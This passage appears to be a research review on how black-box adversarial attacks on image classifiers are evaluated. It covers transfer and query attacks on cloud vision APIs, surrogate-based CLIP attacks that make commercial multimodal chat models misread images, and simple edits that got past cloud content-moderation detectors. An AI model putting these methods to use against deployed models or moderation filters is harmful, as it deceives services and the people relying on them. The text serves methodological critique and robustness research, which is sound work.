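They say that Bandits, the attack that starts each gradient estimate from the previous one, doesn't clip its test images while estimating gradients, so some pixel values can fall below 0 or rise above 255. Bandits compares the loss after adding a pattern to the image with the loss after subtracting it. If part of a photograph is pure white, a real file can't make it any brighter, so the test works in only one direction for those pixels and the estimate gets worse.

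To measure the effect of such mistakes, Wu and colleagues attacked local models and a "cloud API" with SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. The cloud API was DeepAPI, which they wrote themselves and ran on rented Microsoft servers, serving the standard public versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. They queried two commercial services, Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, only to time their responses.

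This makes the experiment a better test of preprocessing but a worse test of real services. The researchers controlled the networks, so they could compare the same kinds of classifier with and without the upload path. But DeepAPI's networks were trained on a public benchmark, it uses the ImageNet labels, and it can return every probability. An attacker may have none of these advantages against a commercial service.

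Square Attack had a lower success rate against DeepAPI than against the local models, and needed more queries. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger search space of a full-size picture. Bandits had a much lower success rate, which Wu and colleagues attribute to bilinear interpolation skipping some pixels, where the true gradient is zero. Both explanations concern resizing, but the experiment changed resizing and encoding together, so it doesn't show how much JPEG compression hindered the attacks.

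SimBA succeeded on about 5% of images in both settings. That rate was too low for preprocessing to reduce it much, so the result doesn't show that SimBA copes well with preprocessing. The version described changes one randomly chosen pixel value at a time. With 1,000 queries it can change at most 1,000 of the array's 150,528 values, or less than 0.7%, each by no more than 0.05. The few images on which it succeeded were probably already close to another class.

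The 5% figure also weakens the paper's broader argument. Wu and colleagues cite reports that black-box attacks succeed over 95% of the time in fewer than 1,000 queries, and argue that such figures are too high for cloud services. But SimBA did just as badly on the local models, where it had the advantages they object to, so most of the gap between 95% and 5% must have another cause, presumably the tight limits on queries and on the size of each change.

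Their other complaint is that querying a service is slow. A local model on a graphics processor can answer over 100 queries per second, while a service typically takes between half a second and two seconds to answer one. Part of their evaluation on DeepAPI took 120 hours for 100 images. Sending queries for many images at once cut the total time by a factor of about five, so the delay is less of an obstacle to someone attacking many images than to someone attacking one. The speedup varies by service. With 20 simultaneous queries, the average time per query fell from 447 to 56 milliseconds on Google Cloud Vision, but only from 1,688 to 1,099 on Imagga.

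### Compression during and after the attack

When every query passes through JPEG compression, the attacker can see from the target's answers whether a change survived. Compression slows the attack, but any adversarial picture it finds works when compressed. An attacker who finishes the picture before uploading it to a site that compresses it cannot check while making the picture whether the changes will survive.

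Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested the second case on a local ResNet-152. They made targeted adversarial examples that caused the model to classify cats as dogs, using a large perturbation budget of 0.1. They then saved the pictures as JPEGs and measured how much the "dog" score fell. They counted a picture as surviving if the score fell by less than 0.05.

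| Attack | Lost less than 0.05 | Lost less than 0.3 | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.50 |
| SimBA with wave patterns | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0.50 |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% | 0.50 |
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.15 |

ECLIPSE, their own attack, blurs its gradient estimates. They think ECLIPSE and Square Attack did better because they make coarser changes, which JPEG preserves better than fine ones. But the table shows lost confidence, and some pictures that failed the 0.05 test may still have had "dog" as their top label. Even a small loss of confidence can also undo an attack that stops as soon as the target class wins. An attacker who expected compression could keep going until the target class had a higher score.

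Transfer attacks seem to lose less from ordinary resizing and cropping. Li, Guo and colleagues found that earlier tests of transfer often fed adversarial examples straight into the target or only resized them. When they restored each target's default preprocessing, the average success rate of a plain iterated attack fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, or by about an eighth, on images the targets had classified correctly before the attack. That difference matters when comparing methods with similar success rates, but choosing a different surrogate has a much larger effect.

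Juuti and colleagues attribute a larger gap to preprocessing. Their targeted transfer attack used 224×224 images and succeeded at the first attempt on 47% to 58% of them against three targets that take that size. Against Inception v3, which needed them enlarged to 299×299, it succeeded on 12%. But the surrogates included relatives of the other three targets and none of Inception v3. That could account for much of the difference, since adding VGG-11 to the surrogates in a later test raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 54% to 85%.

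### Preparing for unknown preprocessing

An attack can fail badly when its input goes through a processing step that the designer didn't plan for. *MissClick* (2026) studies attacks on models that locate where to click on a screen. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the untargeted success rate on one model from 75% to below 21%, and the targeted rate to below 5%. The attack wasn't designed to withstand either step, and the paper warns that the results don't establish robustness against an attack that is.

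An attacker who doesn't know the target's preprocessing can vary it while making the adversarial example. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), the target first finds and crops the face, and the attacker doesn't know which face detector it uses. Building the likely variations into the attack improved transfer to every alternative detector tested. When the attacker's original guess about the detector was right, this weakened the attack slightly but did not lower the success rate.

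A larger perturbation can also make up for a mismatch. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) is about Magika, which classifies files by reading selected bytes. Changing where the target read its bytes greatly reduced transfer from the released model. Once the perturbation was larger than those used in the target's training, the success rate returned to nearly 100%. This result may not carry over to photographs, where a larger change is easier to see.

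Attackers who can query the service can also work out its preprocessing before they start the attack. If blacking out the border of a picture leaves every score exactly the same, the service probably crops the border off. If the service returns only labels, this test needs a picture close to the decision boundary. Either way, the queries count as part of the preparation.

### Transfer to four cloud platforms

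Users of a commercial service can't see its preprocessing, and usually can't see its training data or full label list. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer attacks under these conditions on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, and the Chinese services Baidu and Aliyun. They combined different surrogate models with nine attack methods to create 180 settings, and made adversarial versions of the same 200 photographs in each setting.

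They trained their object-recognition surrogates on only ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 images per class, although some surrogates started from weights trained on all of ImageNet. The services had been trained on far more data, and their architectures were unknown.

Deciding whether an attack had worked also took some effort. Rekognition labelled one baseball picture "sports" (91.7%), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). If only the top label counted, this correct answer would be scored as a mistake, and an attack that did nothing would appear to succeed. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand which of each service's labels fit each class. They counted a picture as misclassified only if none of those labels scored above a threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two services.

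The first column of results below is the average for ResNet surrogates across all attack methods. The second is for a much cruder method, which randomly adds 0.1 to or subtracts 0.1 from each pixel value and tries again, up to 1,000 times, until the picture fools the surrogate.

| Service | Average misclassification rate | Random-sign noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
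| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% |

These rates include any photographs that the service would have got wrong without an attack, so the share caused by the attacks is smaller. Mao and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank the services, because the results depend on the chosen classes and label lists.

The random noise did better than many of the gradient attacks with the same L-infinity budget. It changes every value by the full amount allowed, and Mao and colleagues found that success depended much more on the overall (L2) size of a change than on the largest change to any single value. Here, following the surrogates' gradients seems to have helped less than making a larger overall change.

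Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, got an even stronger result without a surrogate. They tested services on five cloud platforms that screen pictures for violence, politicians or pornography. Simple edits such as adding noise, changing the brightness or converting the picture to grey got past the detectors about 100% of the time. The edits are easy to see, but the subject stays recognisable. Because such simple edits can succeed, a demonstration of an attack on a service needs a comparison with plain noise of the same size, which many demonstrations leave out.

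Several laboratory findings also did not hold in Mao and colleagues' tests. Pretraining made the surrogates more accurate, but on object recognition it lowered the untargeted success rate by about two percentage points and raised the targeted rate by about the same amount. No type of surrogate did best everywhere. As in laboratory tests, the single-step gradient attack transferred better than its iterated version, which fits the idea that many small steps overfit to the surrogate.

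### Google Cloud Vision in 400 queries

Juuti and colleagues combined public surrogates with queries. Like the top-$k$ attack by Ilyas and colleagues, their attack, PRISM, starts from a picture of the target class. But it takes its gradients from about ten public ImageNet models, so it finds a direction without queries. A variant uses a random selection of the surrogates at each step.

In the laboratory tests, the target returned only its top label and that label's score, and the attacker didn't know the input size or the resizing method. With a limit of 1,000 queries and a budget of 0.05, PRISM succeeded on 69% of images for Inception v3 and 88% to 95% for three other ImageNet networks. The successful attacks took a median of 8 to 11 queries. The 2018 attack reached 88% to 94% on the same networks but took about 29,000 to 44,000 queries on average.

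They then tried Google Cloud Vision, using the skiing photograph from the earlier attack and the target label "Canidae", the dog family. In January 2019 they needed about 400 queries with a perturbation budget of 0.05. By May they needed about 500 on average, with a budget of 0.1. They estimate that the 2018 attack had taken about 20,000 queries. At the prices of the time, the cost per picture fell from about $26 to about $0.60.

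This was a proof of concept on one picture, so it gives no success rate, but it shows that surrogates trained on ImageNet can help against a service with private data and different labels. The attack also had to pass through the real upload path. PRISM needed roughly 40 times as many queries on the service as on the ImageNet targets, so the reduction in queries was much smaller than the laboratory results would suggest. Part of that increase came from querying every intermediate picture instead of waiting until the change was within the allowed limit, which made 40 queries the minimum. The researchers did this because they expected the surrogates to be less reliable.

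### Why laboratory and service results differ

A deployed service can be harder to attack than a laboratory model because its upload path is unknown, its training data is private, its labels differ and its answers are slower. It can also change during the study. By March 2019, the adversarial picture that Ilyas and colleagues had published no longer fooled Google Cloud Vision, and Juuti and colleagues had to double their perturbation budget within four months. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which covers newer commercial systems, warns that updates and output settings can change the answers even when another researcher uses the same model name and prompt.

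Attacks can also succeed more easily on a deployed service than on a laboratory model. A service with thousands of overlapping labels gives an untargeted attack many ways to succeed, especially if the researcher counts any change in the top label. Demonstrations often use larger budgets than benchmark tests, and a few chosen pictures instead of a random sample. A laboratory model may also be harder to fool because its makers trained it to resist attacks, while a company may have cared only about accuracy on ordinary pictures.

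A test on a deployed service can't confirm or refute a laboratory result unless the two tests share a budget, a goal and a rule for success. Mao and colleagues got averages of 6% to 23% using weaker surrogates, mostly older attack methods and different targets, so their results don't show that the transfer rates above 90% in recent ImageNet tests were wrong.

### Public encoders against commercial chat models

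Newer tests use much better surrogates to attack multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures as well as text. These models normally begin with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding and gives similar embeddings to pictures with similar content. The surrogate is often CLIP, a family of public encoders trained to match pictures with captions.

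Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used the ordinary iterated gradient attack on a group $E$ of public CLIP encoders. To make a source picture $x$ look to the encoders like a target picture $t$, they solved

$$\max_{x'} \sum_{f \in E} \cos\big(f(x'), f(t)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $f(x')$ is the embedding that encoder $f$ gives to the altered picture. The attack needs no list of classes, so the question of label overlap disappears. The attacker has no knowledge of the target's weights, architecture, training or hidden instructions, which comes close to the pure black-box setting that Jalwana and colleagues wanted researchers to test.

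In one experiment, the researchers took photographs of ten celebrities and altered each to resemble each of the other nine, with a budget of 8/255. They asked four commercial or openly released models who was in the picture. The models named the attacker's chosen person in 22% to 54% of cases and failed to name the real one in 84% to 96%. The 84% to 96% could include photographs that a model wouldn't have recognised even unaltered. Pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise, presumably because the models could still read the text, and the researchers raised the budget to 32/255 for some of these.

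Zhang and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a real attacker could test several versions privately and use only one that works. That is plausible, but such an attacker would be querying the target and so would no longer fit the strict definition.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures. The attack, IAU-FOA, matches parts of the two pictures as well as the whole, and varies brightness and colour while it runs. The surrogates were three CLIP encoders and two other public models, and the budget was 16/255. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o scored the commercial model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture as similar.

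The first set of targets had two versions each of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The second had five newer models, tested in August 2026. The older attacks in the table used the same surrogates and budget.

| Attack | Average success, six models | Average success, five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| COA | 0.1% | not tested |
| AnyAttack | 0.6% | not tested |
| M-Attack | 34.8% | not tested |
| M-Attack-v2 | 53.7% | 41.7% |
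| MPCAttack | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| IAU-FOA | 75.0% | 66.7% |

The near-zero rates for the first two attacks suggest that the scoring rule almost never counts an ineffective attack as a success, whereas ordinary errors could add to the rates in Mao and colleagues' study. They also show how much the attack method matters, since the attackers had the same information in every row.

Jia and colleagues chose several of IAU-FOA's settings by comparing success rates on the first six commercial models, using 100 pairs of pictures. An attacker with no queries couldn't do that. The five newer models are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose the settings. IAU-FOA's average fell by 8 points on them, less than the 12 and 14 points that its two closest rivals lost, so the tuning probably didn't contribute much.

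On 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average success only from 85.5% to 80.3%, although a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. The source pictures were only 224×224, so the services may not have needed to shrink them. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports examples that went through the whole upload path of commercial models' ordinary browser interfaces. In one, three models described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants and their surroundings. These are selected examples, but they show that real uploads don't always destroy the perturbation.

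The results count against the strongest version of the claim that transfer depends on shared benchmarks. Targeted attacks used to transfer worst, but here more than half succeeded, even though the attackers were not given the target's dataset and its labels were not matched to the surrogate's.

These results don't show that shared data is unimportant. Public encoders are trained on huge collections of web pictures, and commercial models probably are too, so their training data may include similar pictures or even many of the same files. The targets may also use encoders closely related to CLIP. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a reference CLIP encoder, 52% on the EVA-CLIP variant, and 45% and 39% on two encoders outside the CLIP family. These figures are rounded and tentative, but they suggest that part of the attack depends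 on features particular to CLIP.

So the attacker no longer has to know what the surrogate and target have in common, but may still benefit from those similarities. Tests on commercial targets can't measure this benefit unless the targets' owners disclose the encoders and training data. Researchers could instead measure it by training encoders of the same design on separate web collections and testing how well attacks transfer between them.

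## Comparing attacks that assume different things

Researchers usually introduce a new attack with a table in which it beats the older ones. If the new attack had surrogate models and the older ones didn't, the table can't show whether it won because of its search method or the extra information. Suya and colleagues demonstrated this problem in their 2023 survey by adding one line to a published comparison.

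### The same surrogates for both attacks

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, had proposed a better way to choose the random directions that many attacks test. Random changes to the pixels often leave a network's class scores almost where they were. Their method, output diversified sampling (ODS), picks a random direction among the scores instead. It gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1, then finds the pixel change that raises the weighted sum of the scores fastest:

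$$v = \frac{\nabla_x\big(w^\top g(x)\big)}{\|\nabla_x\big(w^\top g(x)\big)\|_2}$$

Here $w$ contains the random weights and $g(x)$ is the vector of a surrogate's scores. With a VGG-19 surrogate, these directions changed the outputs of a ResNet-50 target about ten times as much as Gaussian noise did. Surrogates with random network weights gave no such benefit, so the method relies on what the surrogate has learned.

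ODS-RGF uses these directions in place of the random ones from which RGF estimates a gradient. Tashiro and colleagues compared it with Square Attack in targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, using 300 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 60,000 queries per image. ODS-RGF had four public ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, while Square Attack had none.

Suya and colleagues' Hybrid-Square combines Square Attack with surrogates. It makes a candidate adversarial example on the surrogates, sends it to the target, and runs Square Attack only if the candidate fails.

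| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | four | 100% | 117 |

(The survey's caption gives all three attacks surrogates, but the first row repeats the original result without them.)

ODS-RGF's lead over plain Square Attack was already doubtful, because its average query count seems to leave out the seven images on which it failed. If each failure counted as 60,000 queries, the average would be about 2,600, slightly worse than Square Attack's.

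The original comparison changed both the search method and the information available to the attack. In another test on the same target, RGF without a surrogate succeeded on 25% of images within 10,000 queries. Square Attack's average of 2,317 queries implies that it succeeded on at least three-quarters of images within that limit. RGF is therefore the much weaker search on this target, and it looked stronger in the original comparison because it used surrogates.

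Most of Hybrid-Square's saving probably comes from candidates that worked immediately. If the remaining images took as many queries as an average Square Attack, about 95% of the candidates must have transferred. In that case, the figure of 117 queries reflects Square Attack much less than it reflects how similar ImageNet classifiers are, which is the overlap that Jalwana and colleagues object to.

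The surrogates Hybrid-Square used are also uncertain. Suya and colleagues say they followed the original setup, whose surrogates were VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. But the appendix they cite for the transfer step lists a different group, which includes a ResNet-50. If they used that group against a ResNet-50 target, one of the surrogates may have been the target, in which case 117 would be far too low.

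Assuming the surrogates were the original ones, the test shows that ODS-RGF was not the best use of them for this task, but not that ODS directions are useless. Tashiro and colleagues also compared ODS-RGF with P-RGF, using the same single surrogate, a ResNet-34, for both. In targeted attacks with an L2 budget, P-RGF took 2,296 queries and succeeded on 97.0% of images, while ODS-RGF took 1,043 and succeeded on 99.3%. Both attacks had the same information, so the difference is due to the method.

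Suya and colleagues also did not retest the L2 comparison with Square Attack, where the gap was much larger (11,647 queries against 1,285 in targeted attacks). In untargeted L-infinity attacks, Square Attack was already slightly ahead, with 60 queries against 78, and Tashiro and colleagues called the two attacks comparable under that norm.

Hybrid-Square had its own advantage, because it began with a transfer attack and ODS-RGF didn't. Tashiro and colleagues tried running a transfer attack before ODS-RGF, and report that the combination was comparable to TREMBA. Starting both searches from the same transfer-attack candidates would show which one does better on the images where the transfer attack fails.

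The same paper has a label-only comparison with this problem. After 10,000 queries, the Boundary Attack with ODS directions reached a median L2 perturbation of 0.57, compared with 1.79 for HopSkipJump, but only the Boundary Attack had surrogates. Here Tashiro and colleagues did test a less well-informed attacker, whose surrogates were trained on 100 ImageNet classes that didn't appear among the attacked images. The median rose from 0.57 to 0.98, which is still better than HopSkipJump's, and the increase shows how much of the lead depends on good surrogates.

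### Different rules for success

Two attackers with identical information can still report rates that nobody should rank, because papers differ on what counts as a success. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, in *Back in Black*, their survey of 20 black-box attacks, describe each paper's rule with a threat vector of three ones and zeros:

$$W = [w_c,\; w_q,\; w_\epsilon]$$

The first entry is 1 if the target must give a wrong class (or, in a targeted attack, the class the attacker chose). The second is 1 if the attack must finish within a query budget, and the third is 1 if the change must stay within a perturbation budget. A zero means the paper doesn't use that condition.

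Their example compares two untargeted, score-based attacks on Inception v3. They report a success rate of 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, though their results table lists 98% for ZO-ADMM. They mark Square Attack as $[1,0,1]$ because its changes had to stay within an L2 size of 5, and ZO-ADMM as $[1,0,0]$ because its changes had no size limit.

If ZO-ADMM fooled the classifier on all 100 pictures but kept the change within 5 on only 80, its success rate under Square Attack's rule would be 80%. If it kept every change within 5, the rate would be 100%. The published figure is compatible with either rate, or any lower one. An attacker with no limit on the change could always succeed by replacing the dog photograph with a photograph of a teapot.

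The 20 attacks fall into five groups:

| Conditions for success | Number of attacks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| wrong class, perturbation budget | 9 | Square Attack, TREMBA, RayS |
| wrong class only | 6 | ZO-ADMM, ColorFool |
| query budget only | 2 | qFool, GeoDA |
| wrong class, query budget | 1 | HopSkipJump |
| all three | 2 | QEBA, SurFree |

By this count, only two papers in the survey used all three conditions. The two attacks in the third row report the median perturbation after a fixed number of queries. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues object that this doesn't show how many images the target misclassifies. That objection seems misplaced, since a label-only attack normally keeps the image misclassified from start to finish. The median does not, however, show how many images end up within a given perturbation budget.

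The coding of the query budget is also questionable. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues mark Square Attack, P-RGF and PPBA as having none, although the first two had a limit of 10,000 queries and PPBA had 2,000. Their results table lists success rates on Inception v3 of 99.7% for Square Attack and 67.9% for PPBA, with the same L-infinity budget and the same vector. A reader who trusted the vector would think the rates were comparable, even though Square Attack could make five times as many queries. Changing the zeros to ones wouldn't solve this because, as they acknowledge, the size of each budget has to match too.

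The vector also leaves out what the attacker knew. Square Attack and TREMBA have the same vector, although TREMBA's generator was trained using four public classifiers. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues compare Square Attack's 73 queries on a ResNet-50 with TREMBA's 27 on a ResNet-34, but the only difference they mention is between the targets. A fair ranking needs the vector, the budgets behind it, and a grouping of attacks by data and access like the one Suya and colleagues proposed.

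### Equal steps and equal time

Papers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps along the surrogate's gradient, typically ten for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks have no real convention. Suya and colleagues used 40 steps, following one of the few papers that had tested targeted attacks.

One step can take much more computing in one attack than in another. *RobustBlack* counts 10 runs of the surrogate for ten steps of the momentum attack MI-FGSM, and about 150 for ten steps of Admix, which blends other pictures into the one under attack.

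Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201 using four surrogates, first for 100 steps each and then for 30 minutes per batch of five pictures. After 100 steps, SMI-FGSM, which steadies the gradient by combining it across regions of the picture, had a slightly higher success rate than MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with randomly altered copies. But MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast, so it took about twice as many steps in the half hour and did better. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with enough steps, in less time than Admix took for 40.

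The ranking of attacks that query the target can also depend on whether they are compared by query count or running time. Suya and colleagues compared two untargeted label-only attacks on Inception v3: RayS and an attack using Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of earlier answers to choose each new query. The Bayesian attack did better than RayS at low query counts but much worse for the same running time, because it takes so long to choose each query. An attacker who pays for each query might prefer it, while someone attacking a model on their own machine would probably prefer RayS.

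Equal time isn't a neutral standard either, because running time depends on the graphics card and on how well the code is written. Suya and colleagues measured everything on one machine and used only 100 images. With that many images, a success rate of about 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences between attacks could be due to chance. Plotting success rate against both steps and time would let readers apply their own limits.

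Running a transfer attack for longer can raise or lower its success on the target. Nearly all the candidates fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the DenseNet-201 kept climbing for several minutes, so an attacker who stopped once the surrogates were fooled would stop too early. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, however, success peaked after about ten steps and then declined, although the loss on the surrogates was still improving. Suya and colleagues know of no reliable signal for when to stop. Researchers who pick the best step from a graph of success on the target are therefore using information that a transfer attacker wouldn't have.

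### Targets that nobody has hardened

Most headline success rates come from attacks on ordinary classifiers, trained only for accuracy. The term "black-box" doesn't specify whether the target is defended, so papers often don't mention that it wasn't. *RobustBlack* tests how much a defence matters by running 13 attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, with 5,000 ImageNet images. Its standard perturbation budget is 4/255, compared with the 16/255 common in transfer papers.

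The figures below are untargeted success rates for attacks that all used ordinary surrogates. LGV makes extra surrogates by training one network further and saving copies along the way. BASES and TREMBA query the target in addition to using surrogates.

| Attack | Ordinary, 4/255 | Hardened, 4/255 | Ordinary, 16/255 | Hardened, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
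| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 99.6% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 32.7% |

At the smaller budget, LGV beats MI-FGSM by 32 points on the ordinary network but does no better on the hardened one, so most of its apparent improvement is against undefended targets. The best attack on the hardened network was Square Attack, which uses no surrogate and succeeded on about 16% of images within 1,000 queries.

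Giving the surrogate-based attacks more steps helped little against the hardened network. With four times as many, BASES stayed at 2.6% and TREMBA rose only to 5.2%. A larger perturbation budget helped much more, especially for TREMBA.

AutoAttack, a standard set of strong and mostly white-box attacks, fooled the hardened network on 43.8% of images with the same budget of 4/255. Adversarial examples therefore existed for at least that many images, but the black-box attacks mostly failed to find them, so their low success rates don't show that the network has few weaknesses.

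One reason is that the surrogates had not been adversarially trained. When *RobustBlack* replaced them with surrogates that had been, success against hardened targets rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points. GHOST, which randomly varies a surrogate's internal connections, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% against a very robust transformer. But against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same replacement lowered success by 35 points on average and cut BASES from 81.1% to 17.9%.

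Differences in gradients may explain this. Averaged over 1,000 images, a hardened target's gradient was closer to a hardened surrogate's than to an ordinary one's, even when the two hardened networks had very different architectures. An experimenter who attacks an ordinary target with ordinary surrogates has therefore matched them in a way that a real attacker might not manage. This match is separate from shared images or labels, because all these networks could have trained on the same dataset.

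A defence that does better than another in white-box tests can do worse against an attack that uses a surrogate. Of the nine hardened models in *RobustBlack*, AutoAttack had the least success against one that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. But MI-FGSM, using an ordinary surrogate, fooled this combination on 2.0% of images and a robust network of the type it contains on only 0.6%. Both rates are low. The combination probably did worse because its ordinary half shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates.

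Testing an attack on an undefended classifier can be reasonable, since many deployed classifiers may be undefended too. An 81% success rate is good evidence about those, but it can't support a claim about classifiers in general. Similarly, a 3% success rate on a hardened network doesn't show that an ordinary one is safe.

### One test bench for 59 attacks

When papers use different images, targets, budgets and code, one remedy is to rerun their attacks in a single setup. Zheng and colleagues did this in BlackboxBench, which contains 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks built from interchangeable parts. They ran targeted and untargeted attacks under two norms on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for 14,950 evaluations, each testing one attack on one target in one setting.

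Success rates and query efficiency have improved over the years under these common conditions too, so the progress isn't only a product of friendlier tests. The leaders in each group were:

| Type of attack | Leader in BlackboxBench | Uses a surrogate? |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | MCG, with P-RGF close behind | yes |
| Label-only | CISA | yes |
| Transfer, untargeted | SIA | yes |
| Transfer, targeted | Bayesian Attack | yes |

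The first two rows have the same problem as ODS-RGF, because MCG and CISA use surrogates but were compared with attacks that had none. Zheng and colleagues consider combining surrogates with queries the most promising approach, and note that score-based attacks began to improve in both success and efficiency only in 2022, when newer attacks of this type appeared. Some of that improvement must come from the surrogates. Zheng and colleagues' rankings within each category are more useful for judging methods. For example, Square Attack is the best of the score-based random searches, and RayS is the best of the label-only ones.

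The same thing happens when they combine transfer attacks. Of 98 pairs, the most successful joined SIA, which applies many different transformations to a picture, with a method that attacks several surrogates at once. This pair succeeded 78.5% of the time, compared with an average of 75.1% for pairs that included SIA. It also used more trained networks than a pair limited to one surrogate.

A shared setup can also be unfair. Zheng and colleagues ran most of the query-based attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one, so an attack may have done poorly because it was tested under a norm it wasn't designed for. To check whether their choice of images affected the results, they drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one image per class. The attacks they checked performed about the same on every set.

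They also found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy, which agrees with the surrogate results in *RobustBlack*. A benchmark can either hold constant or deliberately vary whether the models share a training strategy, but its users need to know which.

### Writing a comparable claim

Readers can compare a claim with others only if it states the conditions along with the result. The abstract by Tashiro and colleagues, a good test case, reports that ODS cuts the queries that state-of-the-art black-box attacks need on ImageNet "by a factor of two". The figure refers to SimBA, and the details below are for its targeted version.

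| What to state | The SimBA experiment |
|---|---|
| Goal | a target class chosen at random |
| Target | a public ResNet-50 with no defence |
| Access to the target | class scores, with direct access to the network's input |
| What the attacker has beforehand | four public ImageNet classifiers with ODS, none without |
| Overlap with the target | same dataset and same classes |
| Perturbation budget | none fixed, so the size is part of the result |
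| Query budget | 60,000 per image, with no preparatory queries |
| Local computing | one surrogate gradient for each direction tried |
| Test images | 300, all classified correctly before the attack |
| Result with ODS | 98.3% success, 3,503 queries on average, median L2 change 3.55 |
| Result without ODS | 97.0% success, 7,114 queries on average, median L2 change 7.00 |

An entry on failures belongs there too, but it's unclear from the main text whether the averages include them. This makes little difference here, because even if both averages leave failures out, counting each failure as 60,000 queries only changes the ratio from 2.03 to about 1.95.

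In two or three sentences, the claim becomes:

SimBA made an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 predict a randomly chosen class on 98.3% of 300 images when it used the model's class scores and gradients from four public classifiers trained on the same data. It averaged 3,503 queries. With class scores alone, it succeeded on 97.0% and averaged 7,114 queries. Both versions had a limit of 60,000 queries per image and no fixed perturbation budget.

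This version is much longer than the original, and it attributes the halving to the surrogates and the sampling method together. To attribute it to the sampling method alone, Tashiro and colleagues would have needed a variant of SimBA that used the same four classifiers differently.
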